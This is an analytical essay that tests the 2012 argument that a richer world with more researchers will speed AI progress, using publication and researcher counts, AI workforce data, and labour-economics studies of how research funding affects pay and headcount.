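# More researchers and better-funded universities as a way to faster AI progress

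## The claim that more researchers will speed up AI

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) has always depended mainly on researchers and computing power. Anyone who forecasts the speed of AI progress therefore has to judge how many people will work on it and how much difference their number makes. A common argument is that the world is getting richer, richer countries pay for more research, and more research brings advances sooner. Economists have studied the steps in this argument for decades, mostly in fields other than AI, and have found stronger support for some than for others.

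### The argument of 2012

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon summarised the reasoning in 2012 in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a chapter in the anthology *Singularity Hypotheses*. Both then worked for the Singularity Institute, a Californian non-profit concerned with the dangers of very capable AI. An "intelligence explosion" is a hypothetical process in which machines become good enough at AI research to improve AI themselves, and so quickly surpass human ability. Since the first question is when machines might reach human ability at all, Muehlhauser and Salamon list developments that could bring that date forward and others that could push it back. The number of researchers appears twice among the accelerating factors.

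The claim comes up most directly under the heading "accelerated science". Muehlhauser and Salamon argue that a growing First World (the Cold War term for the rich industrial countries) will have more researchers at well-funded universities, and that these people will be available for research relevant to machine intelligence. They do not claim that the extra researchers will choose AI, only that more people could. The same passage mentions other ways to speed up science, such as better instruments, drugs that sharpen thinking and online tools for collaboration, but those would raise each scientist's output, not the number of scientists.

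The claim also appears under "more hardware". Cheap computing helps AI directly, because existing brute-force methods run faster and researchers can run more experiments and process larger datasets. Muehlhauser and Salamon add that it may also help indirectly, by enlarging the information technology industry and with it the number of researchers in the field. They credit this point to Shulman and Sandberg (2010), *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, a paper for a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich. That paper was mainly about whether hardware as powerful as the human brain would soon lead to software to match. In a blog post about the talk, *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) described the growth of the industry as drawing more clever people into computer science, but he doubted that adding people brings a proportional gain.

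Muehlhauser and Salamon seem to have put little weight on the number of researchers. The *Intelligence explosion analysis draft*, which Muehlhauser posted online for comment before the chapter came out, lists seven accelerating factors, including better algorithms, progress in neuroscience and the selection of embryos for scientific talent. The number of researchers gets one sentence under one factor and half a sentence under another. Muehlhauser and Salamon conclude that it "isn't clear which of these factors" will help, and they expect only that some of them will, across a broad range of scenarios.

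The argument is also only a forecast. *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* never urges governments to train more AI researchers, and it warns that the result might be dangerous. In a 2012 comment, the economist Robin Hanson read the chapter as favoring a slowdown until someone had worked out how to give machines stable and desirable goals. He called this position "value totalitarianism", a hostile label that the person who later reposted his comment was confident Muehlhauser and Salamon would reject. Hanson also thought the timing of AI was mostly irrelevant to the chapter's main worry, which he took to be the old conflict between generations with different values.

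### The figure about world publications

Muehlhauser and Salamon support the point about researchers with one statistic. The number of scientific publications worldwide grew by a third from 2002 to 2007, and much of the growth came from developing nations like China and India. They took this from *Knowledge, networks and nations* (2011), a survey of world science by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy.

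The size of the increase is about right, but the dates are slightly off. The Royal Society counted 5.49 million publications from 1999 to 2003 and 7.33 million from 2004 to 2008, a rise of a third. For the single years 2002 and 2007 it gives 1.09 million and 1.58 million, a rise of about 45 per cent, but that count includes a paper once for each country in its authors' addresses, so growing international collaboration inflates the rise. The Royal Society's sentence about the rise of a third cites the table for 2002 and 2007, which would explain the mix-up. The journalist Tatalović (2010), reporting on a survey by UNESCO (the United Nations agency for education and science), gave a similar figure from a different database, around 35 per cent growth from 2002 to 2008.

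The more serious problem is that the claim is about rich countries, but most of the growth took place in poorer ones. According to UNESCO statistics summarised in ACA's *Developing countries boost their R&D efforts*, the number of researchers in developed countries rose by only 8.6 per cent between 2002 and 2007, to 4.4 million. In developing countries it rose from 1.8 million to 2.7 million, which was roughly seven in ten of the additional researchers. China's share of the world's researchers alone rose from 14 to 20 per cent, as UN News reported in *Number of researchers rising globally but women still in minority*.

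Publications moved in the same direction. According to the Royal Society's press release, *New countries emerge as major players in scientific world*, the American share of authorship fell from 26 to 21 per cent between the two five-year periods, while the Chinese share rose from 4.4 to 10.2 per cent. Applied to the totals above, those shares imply that American output grew by about 8 per cent and Chinese output roughly tripled. These years are weak evidence that a richer First World produces many more researchers.

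The figure fits better if "a growing First World" means one that gains members, as China and others become rich enough to have well-funded universities of their own. A researcher in Beijing can contribute to AI as well as one in Boston, so the conclusion that there will be more researchers still holds. But this growth comes from countries catching up, and from government decisions such as China's target of spending 2.5 per cent of its national income on research and development by 2020. That matters for a forecast because such growth can be much faster than growth in rich countries, and will presumably slow down once the catching up is done.

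Even on the more generous reading, the figure is only loosely related to AI. It covers every discipline, including the social sciences and the humanities. It counts papers, which the Royal Society itself calls an incomplete proxy for scientific output, and a rise in papers could come from more scientists, more papers per scientist or a database that takes in more journals. The figure does show that world science was growing quickly in the 2000s, but not whether AI benefited.

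### The diggers and the ditch

More researchers should speed up research for the same reason that more diggers finish a ditch sooner. The speed of digging is the number of diggers multiplied by how fast each one digs. Similarly, the speed of research is research effort, meaning the total input to research in a period, multiplied by the progress that each unit of effort yields.

The main difficulty with this picture is that easy discoveries run out, which Muehlhauser and Salamon include in their list of obstacles. Researchers tend to solve the easiest problems first (the "low-hanging fruit"), and each later discovery may then take more effort than the one before. In the ditch analogy, the soil gets harder further along. Suppose ten diggers advance ten metres a day in soft ground, but each can manage only half a metre a day in hard ground. It then takes twenty diggers to advance the same ten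 metres a day.

The claim that more researchers will speed up AI has two meanings, which people confuse. The weaker one is that AI will arrive sooner than it would have with fewer researchers, which only requires that an extra researcher contributes something. The stronger one is that AI progress will get faster and faster as the field grows, which requires the number of researchers to grow quickly enough to outpace the increasing difficulty of the research. If ten more diggers join the first ten just as the ground becomes twice as hard, the work goes twice as fast as it would have without them, but no faster than the day before. Muehlhauser and Salamon's heading, "Accelerated science", suggests the stronger meaning, but the argument they give under it supports the weaker one.

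Later forecasters also distinguish research effort from the progress it yields. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the number of human researchers in the field as a proxy for research effort and compares its growth with the rate at which AI software has improved. Another Forethought analysis, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, adds that researchers who work in parallel "step on toes". People digging a ditch can avoid this by spreading out along the line. Researchers often chase the same result or have to wait for someone else's before they can start, so doubling their number may produce much less than double the progress, even when the problems are no harder than before. Unlike the length of a ditch, the distance to human-level AI is also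 not known in advance.

### Four links and how they combine

The argument of 2012 takes the reader from rich countries to faster AI in two sentences. Spelled out, it needs four things to be true:

1. Growth in wealth, or in the information technology industry, raises the amount of money spent on research.
2. More research money leads to more researchers.
3. More researchers produce more ideas.
4. Those ideas speed up AI.

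Worldwide, research spending seems to rise fairly reliably with wealth. The Royal Society's figures put research and development at about 1.7 per cent of world output in both 2002 and 2007, so spending grew roughly in step with the economy. Individual countries vary enormously, though, and being able to afford research doesn't mean a country will fund it. In 2007 Sweden spent nearly 3.7 per cent of its output on research and development, while oil-rich Saudi Arabia spent 0.04 per cent.

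In the same data, the link from more funding to more researchers looks weaker. North America, Japan, Europe and Australasia each raised their research spending by around a third between 2002 and 2007, but the number of researchers in developed countries rose by less than a tenth. Inflation explains part of the gap, because the Royal Society did not adjust the spending figures for it, and the two groups of countries are not quite the same. Higher pay and more expensive equipment could explain more of it. Spending on these may help research, but it does not add researchers.

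The last two links run from people to ideas and from ideas to faster AI. The ditch example showed how the first can weaken. The second holds only if the ideas are about AI, or at least useful to it, and if a lack of ideas is what holds AI back. If the shortage were of computing power, a better-staffed field might have more good ideas than it could try out.

Economists measure the strength of a link by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1 per cent change in another, with everything else held fixed. If a country raises its research spending by 10 per cent and the number of researchers grows by 5 per cent as a result, the elasticity of the number of researchers with respect to spending is 5 divided by 10, or 0.5. An elasticity of 1 means that the two rise in proportion, and an elasticity of 0 means that the first does not respond to the second. The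 elasticity can also be above 1, for instance in a fashionable field that gets more than its share of new money.

An elasticity is meant to isolate the effect of spending on the number of researchers, but in practice it is hard to hold everything else fixed. Between 2002 and 2007, world research spending rose by 45 per cent and the number of researchers by 25 per cent. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 0.55, but this ratio also reflects rising prices and the growing share of the money that went to countries where a researcher costs less.

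Elasticities along a chain multiply. Continue the example with invented numbers, and let the elasticity be 1 from wealth to research money, 0.5 from money to researchers, 0.5 from researchers to ideas and 0.8 from ideas to the speed of AI progress. A country that becomes 10 per cent richer then spends 10 per cent more on research, employs 5 per cent more researchers, gets 2.5 per cent more ideas and speeds up AI by 2 per cent. The elasticity of the whole chain is

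1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2.

None of these links is zero, and three of them look fairly strong on their own, but together they reduce the effect by four-fifths. If the elasticity from money to researchers were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the total would fall to 0.04. Even if every other link were perfectly proportional, the total could not rise above 0.1, so strong evidence for three of the links is of little use if the fourth is close to zero. Large changes have to be calculated with powers instead of by simply scaling the percentages. With a constant elasticity of 0.2, doubling wealth multiplies the speed of AI progress by 2 to the power 0.2, or about 1.15.

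The multiplication covers only the route through researchers. When the same cause affects AI by several routes, the effects add up. Cheap computing may bring more people into the field, and it also lets the people already there run larger experiments. Wealth pays for both salaries and computers. So even if the effect through researchers is small, richer countries and a bigger computer industry could still speed up AI a good deal, mainly through the computers.

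## Who counts as an AI researcher, and how fast their number grows

No good count of AI researchers exists, which makes it hard to measure how strongly wealth or research money affects their number. AI has no licence or register like those for doctors and lawyers. A doctoral student who trains small models could arguably count as an AI researcher, and so could an engineer who keeps ten thousand chips running for a large company, or a hospital statistician who has published one paper on machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data). Forecasters therefore use records that exist for other reasons: papers, conference submissions, doctorates and company staff. The resulting totals differ more than tenfold, and the growth rates differ even more.

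### Authors and papers

The largest recent list is in the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The list includes about 523,000 "top AI authors and inventors" in 2025, all with visible AI output such as papers, datasets or new models. It covers 21 countries, not including China.

Older figures are far smaller. One estimate put the number of people writing machine-learning papers in 2019 at roughly 20,000. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, assumed 50,000 researchers in *GATE* (2025), its model of how AI automation might change the economy. Most of the gap between the 20,000 of 2019 and the 523,000 of 2025 must come from differences in who is counted, because growth alone would have had to average 72 per cent a year. By Stanford HAI's count, yearly AI publications rose from about 102,000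 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, which is just under 9 per cent a year, and in 2024 they rose by only 6.3 per cent.

Even within the Stanford list, national totals depend heavily on who counts as a researcher. The United States has 220,520 of the authors and inventors, India 50,460 and Germany 48,520. But 42 per cent of the Americans hold a doctorate, against less than 19 per cent of the Indians. Counting only people with doctorates reduces the American total to about 93,000 and the Indian total to about 9,300, which moves India from second place to fifth, behind Britain, Germany and Canada as well as the United States.

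Counting only people with doctorates is a crude way to screen for ability, but most headcounts don't screen for it at all. This matters if researchers differ widely in how much they contribute. For example, if the best tenth of a field produces half its progress, doubling the number of everyone else raises the headcount by 90 per cent but progress by only 50 per cent, even if the newcomers are as good as the existing researchers outside the top tenth and crowding makes nobody less productive.

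The number of papers alone doesn't determine the number of researchers. The number of different authors equals the number of papers times the average number of authors per paper, divided by the average number of papers per author. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, drew 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290. If submissions have four authors on average, that makes about 86,000 author listings. These would represent about 43,000 people if each person appears on two submissions, or about 22,000 if each appears on four.

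Submissions can also grow much less steadily than the number of researchers. The conference's separate track for datasets and benchmarks received 987 papers in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025. Submissions grew by 84 per cent in one year and 10 per cent in the next, but the number of people working on datasets probably did not grow so unevenly. Stanford HAI reports total attendance of about 101,000 at the main AI conferences in 2025, but that figure includes online visitors and counts people once for each conference they attended.

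Growth in AI papers was probably a tolerable stand-in for growth in authors up to about 2024, but not since, because AI writing tools mean that papers per author can no longer be assumed to change slowly. arXiv, the repository where scientists post papers before peer review, received 9,869 manuscripts in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, growth of nearly 10 per cent a year across all its subjects. By September 2026 the monthly figure was 40,363, growth of 40 per cent a year, and the AI section had grown more than sixfold in two years. The news site The Insider (2026) reports that arXiv's managers blame AI tools for removing the practical limit on how many papers one person can prepare. Since 1 October 2026 they have limited each author to two submissions a month. According to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, a fairly small share of authors submits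 many of the poor papers.

Counting paper authors also misses people who keep their research secret. Companies produced 87 of the 95 AI models from 2025 that Epoch AI classed as notable, but only 11.5 per cent of AI publications in 2024. An author count therefore gives little weight to the companies that build most of the notable models.

### New doctorates

Counting doctorates avoids the double counting, since hardly anyone earns two. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers university departments in the United States and Canada that train doctoral students in computing. The departments that responded awarded 2,198 doctorates in the academic year 2024–25. Among the 98 departments that gave figures for both that year and the previous one, doctorates rose by 14.4 per cent, from 1,790 to 2,048. At 63 departments with a longer series of data, doctorates in computer science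 alone rose from 897 in 2020 to 1,351 in 2025, or about 8.5 per cent a year.

Only some of these people work on AI. Inside Higher Ed reported that the share was 28 per cent in an earlier edition of the survey. At that rate, the latest total includes about 600 new AI doctorates, though the share may well have risen since.

At six hundred AI doctorates a year, the surveyed departments would need about 150 years to produce the 93,000 people with doctorates on the American part of the Stanford list. The survey does not reach every department, but output was lower in the past, so many of the 93,000 must have trained in other subjects, such as physics, statistics or engineering, or in other countries. The number of AI researchers can therefore grow much faster than the number of AI doctorates, as long as people keep switching into the field.

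The growth rate of doctorates is also easy to misread, because new doctorates are an inflow. The number of researchers grows each year by

(people who join − people who leave) ÷ people already there.

If a field of 10,000 people loses 3 per cent of its members each year and gains 1,000 new ones this year, it grows by 7 per cent. If the next year's intake is 14 per cent larger, like the headline figure in the survey, the field grows by a little under 8 per cent.

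The inflow of new researchers may soon shrink. In the 119 departments that reported figures for both years, the number of new doctoral students fell by 12.8 per cent between 2024 and 2025, from 3,419 to 2,982. Because a doctorate takes several years, the Computing Research Association attributes the record number of doctorates in 2025 to the large intakes of the early 2020s, not to current expansion. Projecting the 14 per cent forwards would therefore mean extrapolating from decisions that universities made around 2021.

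### Staff at the leading companies

The fastest growth is at the companies that build the most capable models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available estimates. Epoch AI estimates that total staff at these companies multiplied by around two to three each year from 2023 to 2025. Whitfill and Wu arrived at the same range for OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022 to 2024. At that rate, staff grows four- to ninefold in two years.

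These figures cover everyone on the payroll, including salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. Cunningham and colleagues warn that staff numbers don't necessarily correspond to researcher numbers, and they ask companies to publish figures that separate researchers from engineers and senior people from junior ones. Companies whose business is growing fast may well have hired other staff faster than researchers, so the number of researchers could be growing much more slowly than total staff. For example, if total staff quadruple in two years while the share of researchers falls from a half to a third, the number of researchers grows by 63 per cent a year instead of doubling.

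Engineers are harder to classify. Someone who gets a training run to work on ten thousand chips may add more to AI progress than someone who writes AI papers, so leaving engineers out would also give the wrong answer. Researchers and engineers probably do different enough work that they should be counted separately, as Cunningham and colleagues would like to do.

More important for a forecast, company growth is partly movement within the field. A researcher who leaves a university or a rival for OpenAI increases OpenAI's staff without increasing the world total. The figures are also somewhat selective, because a company counts as "leading" partly because it grew. And companies can't grow this fast for long before they run out of people to hire. A group that starts as 1 per cent of a field and doubles every year would make up the whole field in under eight years, even if the field itself grew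 by 10 per cent a year.

### One field, five growth rates

The same events can produce all of these growth rates. In a hypothetical field of 10,000 researchers, 1,160 people with new doctorates join during the year and 160 researchers leave. AI tools raise the average output from 1.5 papers per researcher to 2. The leading companies hire 1,000 researchers away from universities and smaller firms, and also hire 2,000 people who do no research.

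| What one counts | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| People doing research | 10,000 | 11,000 | 10% |
| New doctorates | 1,000 | 1,160 | 16% |
| Papers | 15,000 | 22,000 | 47% |
| Researchers at leading companies | 1,000 | 2,000 | 100% |
| All staff at leading companies | 2,000 | 5,000 | 150% |

Only the top row measures the growth of the field, though none of the other figures is a mistake. The differences widen quickly if a forecaster extends these rates. After five years, growth of 10 per cent a year multiplies the starting number by 1.6, while growth of 150 per cent a year multiplies it by 98.

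The right growth rate for a forecast depends on who makes the progress. For AI research as a whole, about 10 per cent a year seems the most defensible guess. AI publications grew at about that rate before writing tools distorted the counts, and so did the number of computing doctorates in North America. Both are indirect measures, and people switching in from other fields could make the true rate higher. If progress comes mainly from a handful of companies, the relevant number is that of their researchers, which has grown several times faster. But much of that growth comes from rich companies attracting people who were already available, which isn't what Muehlhauser and Salamon had in mind in 2012.

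### The First World and the rest

*What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) compared the American share of world science at different dates. At least for the United States, its figures did not support the two forecasters' 2012 description of a growing First World.

| US share of the world total | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| College enrolments | 30% (1970) | 13% (2005) |
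| First degrees in science and engineering | about 20% (1970) | about 9% (2004) |
| Doctorates in science and engineering | 40% (1970) | 15% (2010, forecast) |
| Research and development spending | about 50% (1970) | about 35% (2003) |
| Chemistry papers | 73% (1980) | 40% (2003) |
| All science articles | 39% (1988) | 29% (2005) |
| Citations | 36% (1992) | 30% (2002) |

The American share of research spending or doctorates can fall while the American total rises. If the share of research spending drops from 50 to 35 per cent, American spending still rises as long as world spending grows by more than 43 per cent. If the share of doctorates drops from 40 to 15 per cent, the world total has to grow almost 2.7-fold just to keep the American number level. Freeman and Van Reenen consider the decline in share inevitable, because other countries were catching up in higher education and research.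 The United States had 6 per cent of the world's people in 1970 and could hardly keep 30 per cent of the world's students. China was catching up fastest. American research spending was 13 times China's in 1991 and only 3.4 times in 2003.

The table is therefore consistent with an increase in American researchers, but it shows most of the growth in other countries, as do the Royal Society and UNESCO figures.

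Wealth still seems to matter in AI. Switzerland and Singapore each have about 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants on the Stanford HAI list, and the United States has 65. India, with roughly 1.45 billion people, has about 3.5. This is what we would expect if richer countries can afford more research, but the figures compare countries at one moment and don't show what happens when a country gets richer. The counts for Japan and South Korea look odd. Japan has 6,280 people on the list, fewer than Singapore, and South Korea has 5,960 although it leads the world in AI patents per head. Wealth may not be enough, but it seems more likely that the method of finding people works badly in some countries.

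China's absence from the list is a much bigger gap. Stanford HAI concludes that the United States is home to more AI talent than any other country, but a list without China can't support that. The publication data do include China, which accounted for 17.8 per cent of AI papers in 2024, compared with 11.1 per cent for Europe, 7.6 per cent for India and 7.3 per cent for the United States. Nearly two-fifths of the papers have no recorded country, so the true shares are higher. If those papers are distributed like the rest, China's share is about 29 per cent and the United States' about 12 per cent. China publishes well over twice as many papers as the United States, so it may well have more AI researchers too, though that depends on how many papers researchers in each country write.

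China produces influential AI work as well as a large volume of it. Among the hundred most-cited AI papers of each year, the number with an author in the United States fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while the number with an author in China rose from 33 to 41. American organisations released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones released 30. China received 74 per cent of the AI patents granted in 2024, but American patents receive more than half of the citations in later patents.

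American universities turn many students from other countries into researchers who work in the United States. In 2025, students from abroad earned 64 per cent of the new computer science doctorates for which departments recorded residency. Of the people with new American computing doctorates whose first job the departments could locate, 93 per cent stayed in the United States, according to the Computing Research Association. This fits the "well-funded universities" half of the 2012 claim better than the "growing First World" half. For worldwide AI progress, however, a student's move adds a researcher only if the student would not have done similar work at home.

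Migration among established researchers is small by comparison and matters less than what happens to students. It has also shrunk. According to Stanford HAI, the net flow of AI authors and inventors into the United States fell from a peak of about 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. These are twelve-month rolling averages, so they are presumably monthly numbers. If so, the 2025 figure amounts to only about 300 people a year, in a country with 220,000 AI authors and inventors.

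The number of new computer science doctoral students in the Computing Research Association's group of 63 departments was nearly 16 per cent lower in 2025 than at its peak in 2021. The fall is unlikely to be due to a lack of interest. International applications to computing doctorates in those departments rose by 88 per cent between 2022 and 2025, and domestic ones by 44 per cent, though part of the increase may be the same people applying to more universities. The cause may instead be that universities had less money for places, or that foreign students had more trouble taking them up.

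## Whether research money buys more researchers or higher pay

A government can raise its research budget within a year, but training new researchers takes much longer. An engineering degree takes four or five years in the United States, and a doctorate adds several more. When laboratories suddenly have more money, they at first compete for people who are already qualified, which raises pay. Higher pay attracts students, but many of them choose a field based on pay when they enrol, and the job market may have changed by the time they finish. The number of researchers therefore responds slowly to funding, and sometimes reflects conditions that no longer exist.

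### How pay and headcount divide the money

The wage elasticity of supply, called *e* here, is the percentage rise in the number of researchers when their pay rises by 1 per cent. A forecaster who starts from research budgets needs the spending elasticity of headcount, which is the percentage rise in the number of researchers when spending rises by 1 per cent.

The second figure follows from the first if all the money goes to salaries. The economist Paul Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, begins with the identity

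spending = number of researchers × average pay.

For small changes, the percentage rise in spending on researchers equals the percentage rise in their number plus the percentage rise in their pay. If their number rises by *e* per cent for each 1 per cent rise in pay, spending rises by (1 + *e*) per cent. A 1 per cent rise in spending therefore raises pay by 1/(1 + *e*) per cent and the number of researchers by *e*/(1 + *e*) per cent.

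| Wage elasticity of supply | More researchers if spending rises 10% | Higher pay if spending rises 10% | Researchers if spending doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | × 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.7% | 8.3% | × 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 6.7% | × 1.26 |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | × 1.41 |
| 2 | 6.7% | 3.3% | × 1.59 |
| 4 | 8% | 2% | × 1.74 |

Romer introduces his argument with the case in the top row. If the number of scientists is fixed, one firm can hire more of them only if another has fewer, however generous the subsidy, so all the extra spending goes to higher pay.

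In the other rows, additional researchers are still expensive, because the people already employed get the pay rise too. Suppose a country has 1,000 researchers who earn $100,000 each, and *e* is 0.5. Spending 10 per cent more, or $10 million, adds about 33 researchers, so each one costs about $300,000. In general, an additional researcher costs (1 + 1/*e*) times the normal salary.

In this calculation, a 1% increase in spending can't raise headcount by more than 1%, so it leaves out the possibility that a field gets more than its share of new money. The formula also applies only to spending on salaries, not to what laboratories spend on equipment.

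### Shortages that last

American worries about a shortage of engineers and scientists in the 1950s prompted much of the early research on *e*. In a RAND Corporation study, *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958) asked whether a shortage existed and what "shortage" could mean in a market where pay is free to rise. In a textbook market, employers who can't fill their posts raise pay until the shortage disappears.

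Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, explained how a shortage could persist. According to Syverson (1988), in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*, the explanation relies on several delays. Firms take time to notice that they can't hire at the current salary and to raise it. People take time to respond, and training them takes years. If demand keeps growing in the meantime, the salary that would clear the market keeps rising before actual salaries reach it. Arrow and Capron called this a "dynamic shortage" and regarded it as a normal part of adjustment, not a sign of market failure.

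A companion paper, *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (Arrow, 1958), gives the mathematics. Arrow assumes that demand grows steadily and that pay rises at a rate proportional to the shortage. The shortage then grows from zero towards a fixed limit, and pay rises faster and faster until its rate of increase also levels off.

Suppose that employers want 100 more engineers every year. Each 1 per cent rise in pay removes 20 vacancies, partly because more people apply and partly because some employers give up. Pay therefore has to rise by 5 per cent a year to keep up with demand. If employers raise pay by 1 per cent a year for every 50 vacancies, pay rises that fast only when there are 250 vacancies, and the shortage stays at 250 for as long as demand keeps growing. If employers reacted twice as fast, the shortage would settle at 125, but pay would still rise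 by 5 per cent a year.

Arrow's paper covers many markets, which are connected because physicists, mathematicians and electrical engineers can do some of one another's work. Rising demand for one group therefore also pushes up pay for the others. AI draws people from several neighbouring fields, so a boom in AI could raise physicists' pay even at employers that have nothing to do with it.

According to Kuehn and Salzman's summary, research of the 1950s and 1960s found little evidence of a classic shortage of American engineers in figures on pay, employment and graduates.

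### Freeman's cycle of shortage and glut

Slow training can also make the market overshoot. In *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, Freeman (1976) developed a model in which a shortage of engineers leads to a glut a few years later. Economists call this pattern a cobweb because of the shape it makes on a graph of supply and demand.

Syverson sets out the model's two main equations. In the first, the number of students who start an engineering degree rises with engineers' current starting salaries, falls with salaries in other professions, and depends on enrolment the year before. In the second, starting salaries rise with national research spending and with the output of durable goods such as machinery, and fall with the number of new graduates. A large graduating class therefore lowers starting salaries, so fewer students start the degree and the graduating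 class about four years later is small.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the cycle. Suppose each 1 per cent rise in pay attracts 2 per cent more students, and each 1 per cent increase in graduates lowers starting pay by 0.4 per cent. If pay is 10 per cent above normal this year, the class that graduates four years from now will be 20 per cent larger than normal. Its starting pay will be 8 per cent below normal, so the class four years later will be 16 per cent smaller than normal. Pay will then rise to 6.4 per cent above normal, and each later swing will be a fifth smaller than the one before.

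American engineering enrolment did swing widely. The number of first-year students fell to about 30,000 after 1948, rose to about 80,000 during the 1950s, dipped in the early 1960s and recovered. It fell sharply again in the early 1970s, then climbed to a record in 1982. Freeman's first version of the model, fitted to data from 1948 to 1967, explained roughly 90 per cent of the variation in the quantities it was meant to explain. Syverson extended the model to 1986 and found that it still followed enrolment closely and that the number of young people had no significant effect.

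This is good evidence that students respond to the job market, but weaker evidence that they ignore the future. Research budgets rise and fall over long periods, so a student who looks only at today's salaries will often choose the same field as one who makes a sensible forecast.

Freeman (1982), in *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor*, surveyed estimates of how strongly students respond to pay in various professions. The elasticity was typically below 1 within a year and between 3 and 4 over the long run, though the long-run figure in the paper's abstract is 2 to 3. The elasticity for college enrolment as a whole was only about 1 to 2, because a single profession can also attract students from other fields. Freeman also concluded that the swings in engineering die down unless new shocks set them off.

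These figures describe people who are choosing a career. Older specialists rarely retrain, so the total number of engineers is, as Freeman says, much less elastic, which matters a lot for a forecast.

Suppose the elasticity for students is 3, a degree takes four years, and 5 per cent of engineers leave each year and are normally replaced. A lasting pay rise of 10 per cent makes every entering class 30 per cent larger. After five years, only one of these classes has joined the profession, making it 1.5 per cent larger than it would have been without the rise. The profession is about 8 per cent larger after ten years and about 17 per cent larger after twenty.

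| Years after the pay rise | Wage elasticity of the whole profession | Approximate spending elasticity of headcount |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 0.63 |

So even though the students' strong interest in pay doesn't change, supply would look almost fixed to a government after five years and fairly elastic after twenty. The example leaves out people who switch from other occupations, which would make supply respond faster, and the longer training of researchers with doctorates, which would make it respond more slowly.

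### Students who look ahead

The students in Freeman's model make a rather obvious mistake. They see that engineers are scarce and well paid today, but ignore how many new engineers will graduate with them, even though the lecture halls are full. Ryoo and Rosen replied that students do take these future graduates into account.

Their model, which the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes, has four equations. The first relates engineers' pay to the number of engineers and the state of demand. The second relates the number of new entrants to the pay they expect over their careers, with distant years counting for less, and to the attractions of other professions. The third tracks the number of engineers by adding new entrants and subtracting those who leave. The fourth links the decision to enter with expected future earnings.

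Ryoo and Rosen's model predicts that, other things equal, fewer people will enter engineering when many students are already enrolled, because newcomers expect to compete with them. Freeman's cobweb model also predicts low enrolment around the time of a large graduating class, but in his model students react only after salaries have fallen. Ryoo and Rosen compared several assumptions about how students form expectations, including the cobweb assumption that they consider only current pay. Forward-looking expectations seemed to fit the American data better, which implies smaller swings than in the cobweb model.

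In the published version of *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004), Ryoo and Rosen called enrolment "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects. So they agreed with Freeman that students respond strongly, and disagreed mainly about what students respond to. *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions* applied their framework to Canada and found that the employment of engineers relative to other workers was quite sensitive to research spending as a share of national income, particularly after 1997.

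A more recent boom occurred in petroleum engineering. In the early 2000s, oil prices and exploration rose sharply just as many American petroleum engineers were retiring. Starting salaries rose steeply, and the number of petroleum engineering graduates quadrupled between 2003 and 2013, growing about 15 per cent a year. *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* reports that almost all the additional graduates were American students. Supply can clearly expand a lot in ten years when pay rises enough. But petroleum engineering is a small specialism that people can enter with a first degree, so it probably expands more easily than a field that requires doctorates.

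*Neglected Margins of Adjustment* gives further reasons to doubt that Ryoo and Rosen's results apply to people with doctorates. The delays are longer, so students would have to forecast demand seven or more years ahead. Students may also overestimate their talent and enter a field where the typical researcher earns little. Much of the demand for doctoral students comes from research grants, which pay students to work on projects whether or not employers will want them afterwards.

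In some fields, though, a reserve of postdocs shortens the delay. Postdocs are researchers with doctorates on temporary contracts, usually in a senior scientist's laboratory. Universities and companies can hire them immediately, until the reserve runs out. The reserve was large in biology, where more than 80 per cent of people with new doctorates became postdocs, and very small in the social sciences.

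### Goolsbee's estimate

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, examined how research money affects scientists' pay. He argues that most spending on research and development (R&D) goes to salaries and that the supply of research workers is quite inelastic, so when the government spends more, a significant part of the increase must go into higher pay instead of more research.

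Goolsbee compared the pay of scientific workers with changes in federal research spending. He used the Current Population Survey, the American government's regular survey of households, which records occupations and earnings. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) gives the period as 1968 to 1994. Romer points out that direct federal spending suits this purpose better than tax breaks for research, because a company that claims a tax break may not have done any additional research.

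Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised pay significantly, especially in defence-related occupations. Romer reports that federal research spending rose by 11 per cent as a share of national income during the defence build-up from 1980 to 1984, and that, by Goolsbee's estimates, this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 per cent.

The differences between kinds of engineers support Goolsbee's explanation. Forbes ASAP reports that aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers gained, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, did not. A general rise in engineers' pay would have helped both groups. The comparison is less useful for separating the effect of research spending from that of other military spending, because a defence build-up also pays for aircraft production, which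 needs engineers too.

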